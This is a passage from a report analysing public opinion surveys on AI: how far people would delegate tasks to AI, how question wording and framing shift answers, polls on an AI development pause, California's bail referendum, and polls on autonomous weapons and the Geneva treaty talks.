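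Wheeler and colleagues also asked how much people would want AI to take a leading role if a human and an AI did the task as a team. The average was 2.65, apparently on a scale from 1 to 5. The overall average for how much of the task AI should do was 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, which is equivalent to 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5. People were therefore more willing to let AI do the work than to let it take charge. The difference is modest, and the wording may have added to it, since the leadership question assumed that a human was taking part.

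People who wanted AI to lead more also tended to want it to do more of the task. But once the analysis accounted for trust and other factors, people who thought the task needed more collaboration did not want AI to do less of it. For example, someone may want an agent to find and compare all the flights and still expect to discuss dates with it. A single scale from "human alone" to "AI alone" cannot record both preferences.

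Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a human keeps the final say over important steps. One participant wanted an agent to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming". However, only 8.8% of the written answers mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding what the AI did, while 48% asked it to carry out the task or act for them. The question was about how the AI should do the task and did not mention approval, so some people may have taken approval for granted. The Swiss survey listed a human check among its answer options, and many people chose it. People may rarely think to ask for a check on everyday tasks unless a survey lists one as an option.

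These results probably overstate how much Americans in general would delegate, because everyone in the sample had used AI before and 62% had a positive attitude toward it. In the YouGov survey, 52% of people who used AI at least daily would let it negotiate a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8% of those who never used it.

### What "a human stays in control" may mean

A scale of control works only if respondents understand its steps the same way. In the Swiss survey, one option let AI make the decision, "but a human should always check the decision and intervene if necessary". Some people may have imagined an official who approves each decision before it takes effect, in which case the decision is not autonomous in the sense used here. Others may have imagined an official who reviews decisions afterwards and corrects mistakes, so a refused applicant could lose money before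 anyone looks at the file. In 2023, 26% chose this option and 7% chose AI alone, so the share who preferred autonomous decisions could be from 7% to 33%.

Approval before the decision takes effect can also mean very different things. An official who must approve 240 benefit claims in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, while one who handles 10 can read every file and phone the applicant. A pollster could say in both cases that "a human makes the final decision". The same phrase appears in polls about weapons. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

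Respondents may also take "control" to mean something other than checking decisions. Pew asked about people's control over AI in their own lives, which could mean being able to switch off a feature or refuse to share data. In Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, a pollster writes about fears of AI escaping human control and about workers who want control over what they do and produce. Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that users of AI agents value convenience "but not at the expense of control". For these users, control may mean that the agent does what they asked. When an official checks an applicant's claim, the applicant gains no control in this personal sense, because the official is the one who can overrule the system.

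None of the polls described here reports what respondents thought the human would do. A welfare office could investigate this by randomly assigning people to read more exact descriptions of the human's role. One group could read that an official studies the whole file and can change the decision before the applicant hears of it. Another group could read that an official has two minutes to approve what the system proposes. If support were much lower in the second group, the office could not use majority support for "human control" in general to justify the two-minute check.

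## Arguments and stories placed before the question

A survey can describe the AI system, the alternative and the human's role in plain terms and still put an argument before the question. Just before asking whether AI should decide benefit claims, a pollster might mention a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud, or one that paid claims within a day. Either would be an emphasis frame. In experiments on AI, some arguments have changed opinion considerably and others hardly at all.

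### One sentence and a picture

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested two stories common in news about AI: "social progress", in which technology solves problems and improves lives, and "Pandora's box", in which it gets out of control. In March 2020 they surveyed 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel. One group read that, according to some people, AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences in random order, and a fourth read neither.

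Respondents then said how far they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues reversed the answers about a ban and averaged the three into a score from 0 to 4:

| Text | People | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| Social progress | 504 | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 473 | 2.55 |
| Neither sentence | 469 | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 490 | 2.41 |

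The only statistically significant difference was between the first and last rows, at 0.18 points, or less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Support in each group that read only one sentence did not differ significantly from support in the group that read neither or the group that read both.

The experiment also varied the pictures. People saw an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo, friendly-looking personal robots, menacing machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or no picture. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the smart speaker with the social progress sentence, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film machines with the Pandora's box sentence. Chance has probably widened this gap, because these are the extremes of 16 combinations with about 120 people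 each. But text and picture also match best in these two pairs, which makes pure coincidence less likely.

Everyone, including the group that read neither sentence, first read a definition of AI that included the phrase "computers being able to think for themselves", so even that group did not start from a neutral text. The phrase may have alarmed some people before they reached the Pandora's box sentence, which would have reduced that sentence's effect.

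### A whole news article

In May 2024, another team of researchers tried much longer texts on about 3,000 Americans. They gave 829 people a mock news article of 426 words about how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another 877 people read an article of similar length about the harm AI could do in the same areas, and 1,330 read only a short definition of AI. The table shows how far each article moved average answers, on scales from 1 to 7, compared with the definition alone:

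| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI have a positive impact on jobs, health care and so on? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do you support the further development of AI? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Is it important for the federal government to regulate AI? | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No significant change | +0.31 |

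Support for developing AI differed by 0.91 points between readers of the two articles, or about 15% of the length of the scale. The equivalent figure for the two sentences that Bingaman and colleagues tested is 4.5%. Each article contained several arguments, so the experiment can't show which of them affected support.

The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They could not remove hasty respondents this way from the group that had no article, so the removals may explain some of the difference between that group and the people who read one. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because the same rule applied to both sets of readers.

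The benefits article made people more favourable to AI but did not reduce their support for regulation. Someone can expect AI to improve hospitals and still want the government to supervise it. A company that raised support for AI by advertising its benefits could not assume it had also raised support for fewer rules.

### Three ways to ask about a pause

In the spring of 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause, and 69% supported it. The question mentioned the signatories' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" but no opposing view. In a second poll that April, YouGov therefore randomly assigned 1,000 people to three versions:

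| What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Only the proposed pause | 57% | 22% |
| The letter and its signatories' fears | 61% | 19% |
| The letter, the fears and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

In the third version, critics said that the letter overstated the risks and endangered research with "enormous" benefits. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, but the test was too small to establish this firmly. Only about 333 people saw each version, so the margin of error for the difference between two versions was about 7 points. Mentioning the letter could have raised support by as much as 11 points or lowered it by as much as 3. All three groups had also just answered questions about whether AI might end humanity, so even the plainest version came after a frightening idea.

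The original wording got 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second. This 8-point gap is larger than any between the three versions, but the polls differed in their dates, samples and earlier questions.

Later that month, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 Americans about the pause. Its question said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, gave the view of others who disagreed, and offered a neutral answer. Support fell to 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure. Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the lower figure, though lukewarm supporters could also have chosen the neutral answer. In all these versions, at least twice as many people supported a pause as opposed it, but the results don't establish whether supporters made up half the public or two-thirds.

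One result from YouGov's second poll hints that a concrete story can matter more than an argument. Early in the poll, 43% said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. When the poll later named possible causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race should logically be concerned about its end, but a named cause gives people something to picture.

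### An algorithm as boss

Being subject to an AI decision might change people's minds more than reading about one. A field experiment that began in February 2023 tested this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, and over 1,500 American workers completed it. They first answered a survey and learned that they might get either a $3 task rating comments or a $1 task cataloguing texts. A few days later, each worker read that either an algorithm or a named member of staff had judged them suitable or unsuitable for the better-paid task. In fact, the researchers had decided at random.

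Everyone then read eight expert comments and judged their tone. Some workers got comments about AI, either seven favourable and one unfavourable or the reverse. Others got comments about fashion. Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer asked them whether they would support using predictive algorithms instead of humans for public decisions such as granting parole and allocating food stamps.

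The researchers found no evidence that having an algorithm as boss changed support, whether it had given workers the task they wanted or refused it. The estimated effect was at most about 0.010 on the researchers' scale, and the margin of error makes an effect above 0.025 unlikely. By comparison, favourable comments about AI raised support by about 0.044.

Workers assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the task, and 73% of them correctly said afterwards that an algorithm had assigned them. But an eight-minute job with $2 at stake is a mild experience. Someone whose benefit claim an algorithm had refused might react differently, especially if the survey then asked about benefits.

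The comments had a clearer effect, even after several days. Compared with people who had read about fashion, those who read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support AI deciding where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who read unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. Neither set had much effect on support for using AI in decisions about parole or restraining orders.

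### Why some arguments move answers

Firm prior opinions could explain why some arguments fail. The workers were most opposed to AI in decisions that punish individuals, and these were the decisions on which the comments had little effect. But workers who were sceptical of AI in general at the start became more supportive after reading favourable comments, and their response did not differ significantly from that of other workers. Prior opinion also does not explain the pause results. Few Americans can have had a settled view of a proposal only weeks old, yet adding arguments to the question changed little.

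Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters for the magazine The Argument. In it, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Many people seem to have opinions about AI without having thought much about it, so a good argument might still change their minds.

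The results fit better with the explanation that people responded to information about consequences. The articles and expert comments described specific ways AI could help or harm people, while the Pandora's box sentence and the pause question made only broad claims. When the workers said which comment had persuaded them most, 26% of those who read favourable comments chose one about AI's accuracy and 21% chose one about safety at work. Only 7% chose the comment that AI may judge more consistently than tired or emotional humans. Among readers of unfavourable comments, the most common choice was racial discrimination and unfairness. But the more effective texts were also longer, and people had to spend more time on them. A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing specific and vague texts of equal length.

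There is less evidence on whether presenting a second side cancels the effect of the first. Adding the critics' reply changed support for a pause by one point, and people who read both of the sentences that Bingaman and colleagues tested gave answers close to those of people who read neither. But the one-sided versions had changed so few people's answers that there was little effect to cancel. A better test would give the same people both of the long articles.

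Descriptions of bad consequences do not always persuade people more than descriptions of good ones. The risks article had the larger effect in 2024, but the favourable comments had the larger effect among the workers.

### Surveys that present both sides

Some pollsters present arguments deliberately, because they want to know what people think after hearing a debate. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. Respondents read some background and a policy proposal, rated how convincing they found arguments for and against it, and then said whether they favoured the proposal.

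One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions, such as who is eligible for food stamps, to pass tests before general use. Another was a treaty that would let AI find a target but require a human to decide whether to fire.

| Proposal | Found each argument for it convincing | Found each argument against it convincing | Favoured it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | 77–84% | 59–69% | 79% |
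| Treaty banning autonomous weapons | 74–81% | 60–64% | 74% |

A majority found each of the 14 arguments convincing, including arguments against proposals that most respondents went on to support. Zaller and Feldman's model would predict this if most people hold considerations on both sides. A campaigner could mislead with a survey like this by reporting only that 69% found an argument against testing convincing.

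A debate can include equal numbers of arguments for and against and still favour one side. In the debate on testing, the supporters' arguments included a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud and insurers' programs that wrongly denied treatment. The opponents' arguments were mostly general points about innovation, markets and bureaucracy. If specific consequences persuade people more than general points do, this gave supporters an advantage, although they may simply have had better examples to offer. An argument in favour also came first in every pair.

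The Program for Public Consultation survey had no comparison group that answered without reading the arguments, so it can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. Its 79% support for the testing proposal is an estimate of what Americans would think after about 20 minutes of reading, without being able to question anyone or discuss the subject in a group. Some of that support was reluctant, as only 70% rated the proposal above 5 on a scale where 5 meant "just tolerable". A person who wants no AI in the welfare office could still favour testing it, so the 79% doesn't show that people accept AI decisions on benefits.

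### Polls that look for persuasive messages

Other organisations put arguments before questions to find out which ones persuade people. FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises advocates on communication, tested 32 short messages on 7,867 adults in three survey experiments, described in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). A message comparing biased AI to an echo of the interests of powerful people raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5% compared with no message. An echo message that didn't mention power raised it by 1.75%. With so many messages and several outcomes, a few messages are likely to look effective by chance. Such experiments can help advocates choose words, but the answers of people who saw no message are a better guide to existing opinion.

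The two purposes are harder to separate in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), in which the American polling firm Blue Rose Research combines opinion polls with tests of political videos. In March 2026 the firm asked 6,594 people what the government's priority should be in managing the growth of AI. Of these, 58% chose help for workers who lose their jobs, "even if that means limiting" tech companies' profits. Another 20% chose incentives for innovation, even if companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US", and 22% were not sure. The technology site Gizmodo reported that voters see the spread of AI as a risk to the economy and society.

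*Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, attacks the report as "a Democratic Party messaging document". It calls the question about workers a false choice, because technology that raises productivity tends to raise living standards. The criticism is at least partly right. People may want both policies, and the stated downsides are unequal, since companies would lose some profit under one option and Americans would lose their jobs under the other. In Blue Rose's defence, governments do have to set priorities, and the question named a downside to each option. The firm could have tested the wording by telling half the sample that helping workers might mean slower growth.

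Some of ITIF's other criticisms are weaker:

- It says the poll primed people with talk of an economy "rigged for the elite". But the 64% who agreed with that description answered a separate survey in December 2025. It comes early in the report, which says nothing about the order of questions in the March survey.
- It says the report buries the finding that 44% are optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic, and leads with the 69% who think AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both figures are on the same slide.
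- It says the 44% and 41% reflect "actual public sentiment". It doesn't mention another result on that slide, where 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39% pessimistic. In that version, 29% were not sure.

The last slide gives a sample script from the video tests, which measured how much each video increased support for Democrats. The script claims that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. Nothing in the report suggests that the people who answered the question about workers had seen this video, so the script doesn't discredit the 58% result. But Blue Rose Research's conclusion that "the mandate from voters is clear" is too strong to draw from a forced choice between two packages.

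ITIF itself favours rapid innovation, and the Program for Public Consultation cites a comment on ITIF's website opposing precautionary rules for AI as a source for the case against testing. ITIF says the poll should instead have asked about governments' "frankly poor job" of helping displaced workers, a problem for which it already has an agenda. That question would also steer respondents. ITIF's interest in the outcome doesn't make its criticisms wrong, and anyone can check them against the published wording.

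### California's vote on bail

Voters also hear arguments before they answer, and a single ballot choice can combine several questions. In 2018 California passed a law to replace cash bail, which defendants pay to stay out of jail before trial, with a system based on algorithmic risk assessment. The American Bail Coalition, which represents the bail industry, gathered signatures to force a referendum. In November 2020, 56.4% voted against the law, so cash bail stayed.

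The share of Californians who objected to the algorithm could have been well below or well above the 56.4% who voted no, because the ballot set the algorithm against cash bail. A voter who wanted to keep cash bail would have voted no whatever they thought of algorithms. Someone who disliked both could have voted either way, depending on which they thought was worse. Bansak and Paulson's experiment produced a similar figure from a different comparison, with people considering bail choosing a human over an algorithm about 54% of the time.

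Ending cash bail also didn't require introducing algorithms. In March 2021 the California Supreme Court severely restricted cash bail in the case of Kenneth Humphrey, which concerned whether courts may jail people before trial solely because they can't afford to pay. A survey in 2020 could have separated the two issues by offering a third option, in which judges decided whom to release without using cash bail or an algorithm.

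## Autonomous weapons and the appeal to public conscience

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, cite opinion polls because there has been no binding vote on the weapons like California's referendum on bail algorithms. They argue that large majorities against the weapons show what the public conscience demands. The phrase "public conscience" matters because it appears in treaties on the laws of war.

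### The Martens Clause

The phrase "public conscience" comes from the Martens Clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague Convention and is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate. Under the version in Additional Protocol II to the Geneva Conventions, people in situations existing law does not cover remain protected by "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience". In 2012 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch cited the clause in *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. The group also co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations.

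The campaigners argue that the Martens Clause applies because there is no treaty on autonomous weapons, and that if the public finds the weapons abhorrent, states should treat them as contrary to the public conscience and ban them. A poll can help to show that people find the weapons abhorrent, but it can't settle how much legal force the clause has. Millar and Moon (2015) note in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that legal scholars often disagree about how to interpret the clause.

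Governments were already arguing about the clause at talks in Geneva in 2014. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who spoke at a side event there, described the dispute on the website Good Authority. Opponents of a ban said public opinion was too fickle, divided and easily manipulated to serve as a standard. They added that it might rest on self-interest or on fears caused by hype. Carpenter replied that researchers could test this by asking people for their reasons.

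### Carpenter's survey

In 2013, Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons through YouGov. Respondents read that humans pilot drones remotely, but that "several nations are developing robotic weapons" that can choose targets and fire "without a human in the loop". They then said how they felt about "the trend toward using completely autonomous" weapons in war. About 55% were opposed, and strong opposition was the most common answer.

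The survey also tested the campaign's vocabulary. Some respondents read about "robotic weapons" and a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons", while others read about "lethal robots" and the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". According to Millar and Moon, the wording had no effect. They suggest that people may hardly notice "killer" in a campaign's name. Everyone had also read that the weapons decide when to fire, so the harsher names added little information. With about 500 people in each group, the survey could still have missed an effect of a few points.

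Respondents then explained their answers in their own words. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops or national security, and few mentioned foreign civilians. Among opponents, three of the four most common themes were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. Very few mentioned a robot uprising. Carpenter concluded that the opposition was mainly moral and not the result of hype.

The written answers are better evidence of conscience than the 55%, but the conclusion depends on how Carpenter sorted them. Carpenter classified saving American soldiers as self-interested and saving foreign civilians as humanitarian. A parent who wants fewer soldiers to die may regard that as a moral reason too. Some people may have thought of their reasons only after answering.

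### The polls that campaigners cite

The campaign later commissioned polls in many countries. The best known is Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of …* (2019), a late-2018 survey of 18,795 adults. Ipsos began the question by telling respondents that the United Nations "is reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications" of autonomous weapons. It contrasted these weapons with present-day drones, "where humans select and attack targets", and asked how respondents felt about the weapons' "use" in war.

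| Ipsos poll | Countries | Opposed | In favour or not opposed | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| Late 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| Late 2020 to early 2021 | 28 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

The 2018 question gives no error rates and mentions no enemy with similar weapons. It does compare the weapons with drones that have a human in charge, and its reference to moral implications may have brought moral objections to mind. Opponents then chose their concerns from a list. Of these opponents, 66% agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line "because machines should not be allowed to kill", 54% said they would be unaccountable and 45% expected technical failures. Opponents made up 61% of the sample, so about 40% of all respondents chose the moral objection.

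In the 61% figure, Hungary also counts about as much as India, where 50% supported using the weapons and 37% opposed it. Weighting the countries by population would lower opposition to a little over half, but the Indian sample was more affluent and better connected than the country as a whole, so that figure would be flawed too.

Ipsos asked in 2018 about the use of such weapons, but Human Rights Watch announced that more than three in five people oppose their "development". Someone might want their country to develop a weapon as a deterrent, or to learn how to defend against it, without wanting to use it first. In the 2018 American survey described earlier, support for developing AI for warfare was higher if adversaries were doing the same.

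Human Rights Watch also saw the rise from 56% to 61% as a sign that public sentiment was "hardening". However, Ipsos had slightly revised the question and added three countries. In less than two years, opposition rose by 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey, and fell by 10 in Russia. Changes this large could reflect real shifts in opinion, the new wording, or differences between the samples. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports no further rise in the next poll.

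In October 2019 YouGov asked people in ten European countries, on the campaign's behalf, whether their country should "work towards an international ban" on the weapons, and 73% said yes (Human Rights Watch, 2019). Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, acknowledged that this question differed from the Ipsos one but still saw in the comparison "a clear and growing desire" for action. The figures can't show growth, because the YouGov question was about a ban that would also bind other countries. Someone who would want the weapons if an enemy had them could reasonably prefer that nobody had them.

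Ipsos surveyed opinion on autonomous weapons again in 2024, polling 20,025 people in 27 countries for Lex International. *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) describes the sample and method but gives no results.

### Horowitz's experiment

In 2015 Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who later led the surveys in *Adopting AI*, tested how firm the opposition was. His basic question was close to Carpenter's. He contrasted remotely piloted drones with systems that "can independently make targeting and firing decisions", then asked whether people approved of the United States developing the autonomous systems. Among those who saw only this question, 48% were opposed, 38% were in favour and 15% were unsure.

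Like Carpenter, Horowitz found more opponents than supporters, but opposition was about 7 points lower. Horowitz asked about developing autonomous weapons, while Carpenter asked about a trend towards using them. Horowitz also used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, so we can't attribute the gap to the wording alone.

Other respondents read the same description with a scenario added. The scenarios varied two things:

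- whether the weapons would protect American personnel on ships and bases, or would carry out attacks
- whether they would be more effective than the other options, or no more effective

In a 2016 article, Horowitz found significantly more support for autonomous weapons when the scenario made them seem more necessary. He concluded that opposition was "contextual" and that it was "too early to argue" that the weapons violate the public conscience provision of the Martens Clause.

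Carpenter responded on the academic blog Duck of Minerva that 50% remained strongly opposed even after reading favourable scenarios. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, since only 48% were opposed without any scenario. The 50% may come from a different group or way of counting. Either way, a favourable scenario can persuade many people while many others remain opposed.

### Where Carpenter and Horowitz disagree

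Carpenter's first objection was that the scenarios led respondents towards an answer. On this view, a pollster who wants to know what people think should ask a plain question and let respondents supply the context themselves by explaining their concerns.

In a reply on the same blog, Horowitz argued that people know little about autonomous weapons and will form their opinions while politicians and campaigners debate them. A plain question captures an instinctive reaction, which may not last. Horowitz added that nearly every question frames its subject, including Carpenter's. Carpenter's wording supports this. Respondents read that several nations were developing the weapons, which could suggest an arms race, and the word "trend" could make the weapons' use sound inevitable.

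Horowitz also pointed out that a plain question mixes views of autonomy with views of weapons. A pacifist who objects to every weapon would be counted as an opponent of autonomous ones. Adding a scenario doesn't necessarily solve this. Millar and Moon give the example of asking whether a government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. People could say yes because they want protection from terrorism, without knowing what a phased cyclotron is. Similarly, someone who reads that autonomous weapons would protect sailors may be endorsing the protection of sailors. Millar and Moon have fewer doubts about telling respondents that the weapons are more effective than the alternatives, because this at least distinguishes them from other ways of doing the same job.

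Carpenter also objected that none of the scenarios had the weapons malfunctioning, killing civilians or making war more likely, although respondents in the 2013 survey had raised such concerns. Horowitz replied that some participants had read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He said he had included no scenario in which they were worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them, and he wanted to test whether favorable information about them could weaken that opposition.

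This is a sensible design for that purpose. If even the most favourable scenarios had failed to raise support, the campaign's case would have been much stronger. But describing the weapons as "no more effective" only denies them an advantage, and an experiment that includes no arguments against them can't predict opinion after people have heard both sides of a debate.

Carpenter's most basic objection was that the scenarios measured expedience instead of conscience. If a survey describes a bomb that only torture can stop, more people will say they support torture, but they may still think it is wrong. The laws of war balance military necessity against humanity, and Carpenter thought Horowitz had asked people to consider only necessity.

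In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, a longer version of the reply, Horowitz answered that nothing in the Martens Clause limits the public conscience to beliefs about right and wrong, and that even if it did, weighing costs and benefits can be a way of making a moral judgment. Horowitz also denied having claimed to measure the public conscience.

That denial weakens the article's own conclusion. If the answers that changed were not part of the public conscience, the change is no reason to think it is too early to invoke the clause. Campaigners face a similar problem, because a majority against the weapons supports their legal argument only if the opposition comes from conscience. The 61% alone doesn't show that it does, but the written answers Carpenter collected are some evidence of it, at least in the United States.

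### What later studies support

Carpenter was right that the scenarios should include the risk to civilians. In the drone experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, people were far more likely to choose the autonomous drone when they read that it was safer for civilians.

But this result also counts against Carpenter's claim about expedience. Sparing civilians is a humanitarian reason, and it changed a great many answers. People who believe an autonomous weapon would kill fewer innocent people can accept it without ignoring their consciences.

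The plain question is also harder to defend now as a direct measure of conscience, because people who see no error rates tend to assume that the weapons make many mistakes. That belief may be correct, but unlike a principle, it could change with new evidence.

*Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) gives each side some support. Horowitz and Maxey used two surveys of Americans to sort people by whether they held their views as moral convictions and whether they cared about the nature of the weapons or the results of using them. Moral conviction was common, as Carpenter had argued, but people opposed the weapons for different reasons. Some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. A poll that reports only the share opposed combines people who would never accept the weapons with people who would accept them if they worked well.

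Dislike of weapons can't explain all of the opposition, although Horowitz's worry about confusing autonomy with weapons was reasonable. When Rosendorf and colleagues asked people to choose between two armed drones, most rejected the autonomous one when the risks were equal. Millar and Moon describe an earlier study in which participants considered an armed Predator drone, first under remote control and then with the ability to select its own targets. Some who had supported the remote-controlled version for practical reasons rejected the autonomous one on the principle that humans should make life-and-death decisions. However, only the first description mentioned keeping pilots out of danger, so the two versions differed in more than autonomy.

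### Six military uses of AI in nine countries

"Killer robots" are also only one military use of AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six uses, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Ipsos did the fieldwork from late January to early March 2026 in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Three of the uses involve lethal force and three don't. Within each set, the human's role shrinks from one use to the next. The table gives the averages for three countries:

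| Use of AI | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.33 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.10 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.99 | 4.71 | 4.91 |
| Identifies possible targets for future air strikes | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.92 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.80 |
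| Destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.15 |

In all nine countries, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the non-lethal ones and gave the autonomous lethal system the lowest score. Removing the human mattered more when the system could kill. The American average fell by 0.52 between the last two lethal uses and by 0.16 between the last two non-lethal ones. These differences are only a rough measure of the effects of lethality and human control, because the six descriptions also differ in other ways. For example, recommending evacuation routes sounds like a way of saving lives.

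The paper gives the midpoint of the scale as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4. Only the British average for the autonomous lethal system is below 4. These results look much more favourable than those of the Ipsos polls, in which 54% of British and 52% of American respondents opposed the weapons. But the newer survey described a "defence system" that destroys enemy units on a battlefield, while Ipsos asked about autonomous weapons in war generally. Jungherr and colleagues expect that a question about an offensive weapon would have met more opposition. Opinion may also have changed in the seven years between the surveys, and an average slightly above 4 doesn't necessarily mean that most people approve.

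The same respondents also rated how far they agreed that, without human control, machines should "never be allowed to make decisions about life and death". Americans averaged 6.05 out of 7. If everyone who agreed with this had rejected the autonomous defence system to the same degree, the two averages would add up to about 8. They add up to 10.36 for the American respondents, 10.02 for the British and 10.96 for the Spanish. Many people must therefore have agreed with the principle and still found the system fairly appropriate.

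Some respondents may have thought that a human who switches on a defence system remains in control of it, or pictured it destroying vehicles and drones instead of people. Others may not have noticed that their answers conflicted. A campaigner could use the first question to report near-universal opposition to machines that decide whom to kill, and an arms manufacturer could use the second to report cautious acceptance of such a machine.

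About 22% of American and 33% of French respondents gave no rating for the autonomous system in the second question, compared with 7% and 10% for the statement of principle. People seem to find it easier to have a view on whether machines should decide about life and death than on a particular weapon.

Jungherr and colleagues also examined who supported the six uses taken together. Support was highest among people who thought AI was good for society, and was also higher among those more willing to use military force. Moral opposition to autonomous weapons was almost unrelated to the combined score. Moral opposition was about eight times as strongly associated with lower ratings for the autonomous lethal system alone, but belief in AI's benefits was still the better predictor of those ratings.

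People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, as were people with more confidence in international rules. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite in both cases. They suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may not want to leave it to their enemies. Both associations could also arise if some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them and so choose high numbers throughout.

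A figure of 61% against "killer robots" therefore doesn't measure opposition to military AI. Most of the uses in this survey leave the decision to a human, and a person can oppose autonomous weapons but still want the army to analyse satellite images with AI. A defence ministry could just as easily make the opposite mistake and present the British average of 4.61 for all six uses combined as public support for military AI, although the average for the autonomous weapon is 3.89.

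### Polls and the negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. Campaigners use polls there to argue that governments disagree with their citizens. Amnesty International USA pointed out that Russia and the United States had refused to support treaty negotiations in November 2018, although 59% of Russians and 52% of Americans in the Ipsos poll opposed the weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots* presents the same poll as support for the campaign's demand that it is "time to negotiate a treaty".

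The talks work by consensus, so one government can block a decision that most others want, regardless of poll results at home or abroad. In 2018 Russia used this rule to prevent treaty negotiations. Campaigners have also sought support in the United Nations General Assembly, which does not need consensus. After the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) cited the "wide and growing state support" for the resolution as a reason to start negotiating.

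The latest attempt in Geneva was a review conference in November 2026. Russia held up the talks at the start in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Two days later the International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged governments to act without delay to protect "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Midway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. At the end of 2018, Human Rights Watch had counted 28 countries that wanted a ban. The campaign has clearly gained support among governments, but the two counts are not directly comparable, because a binding instrument could restrict the weapons without banning them all.

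Ziegler (2026) writes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 states in the convention could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026), they decided on 20 November that a group of experts would continue drafting rules until 2028. The group will also recommend whether the rules should be legally binding.

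The Ipsos polls of 2018 and 2021 offer little guidance on that question. Ipsos asked whether people opposed the use of the weapons, but opponents may want a binding treaty, voluntary rules or a decision by their own government alone. Carpenter's second question, about a campaign for a global treaty, and YouGov's question about a ban came closer. None of these surveys covered what people would want if Russia or the United States refused to sign.

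## Public-input exercises on how AI should behave

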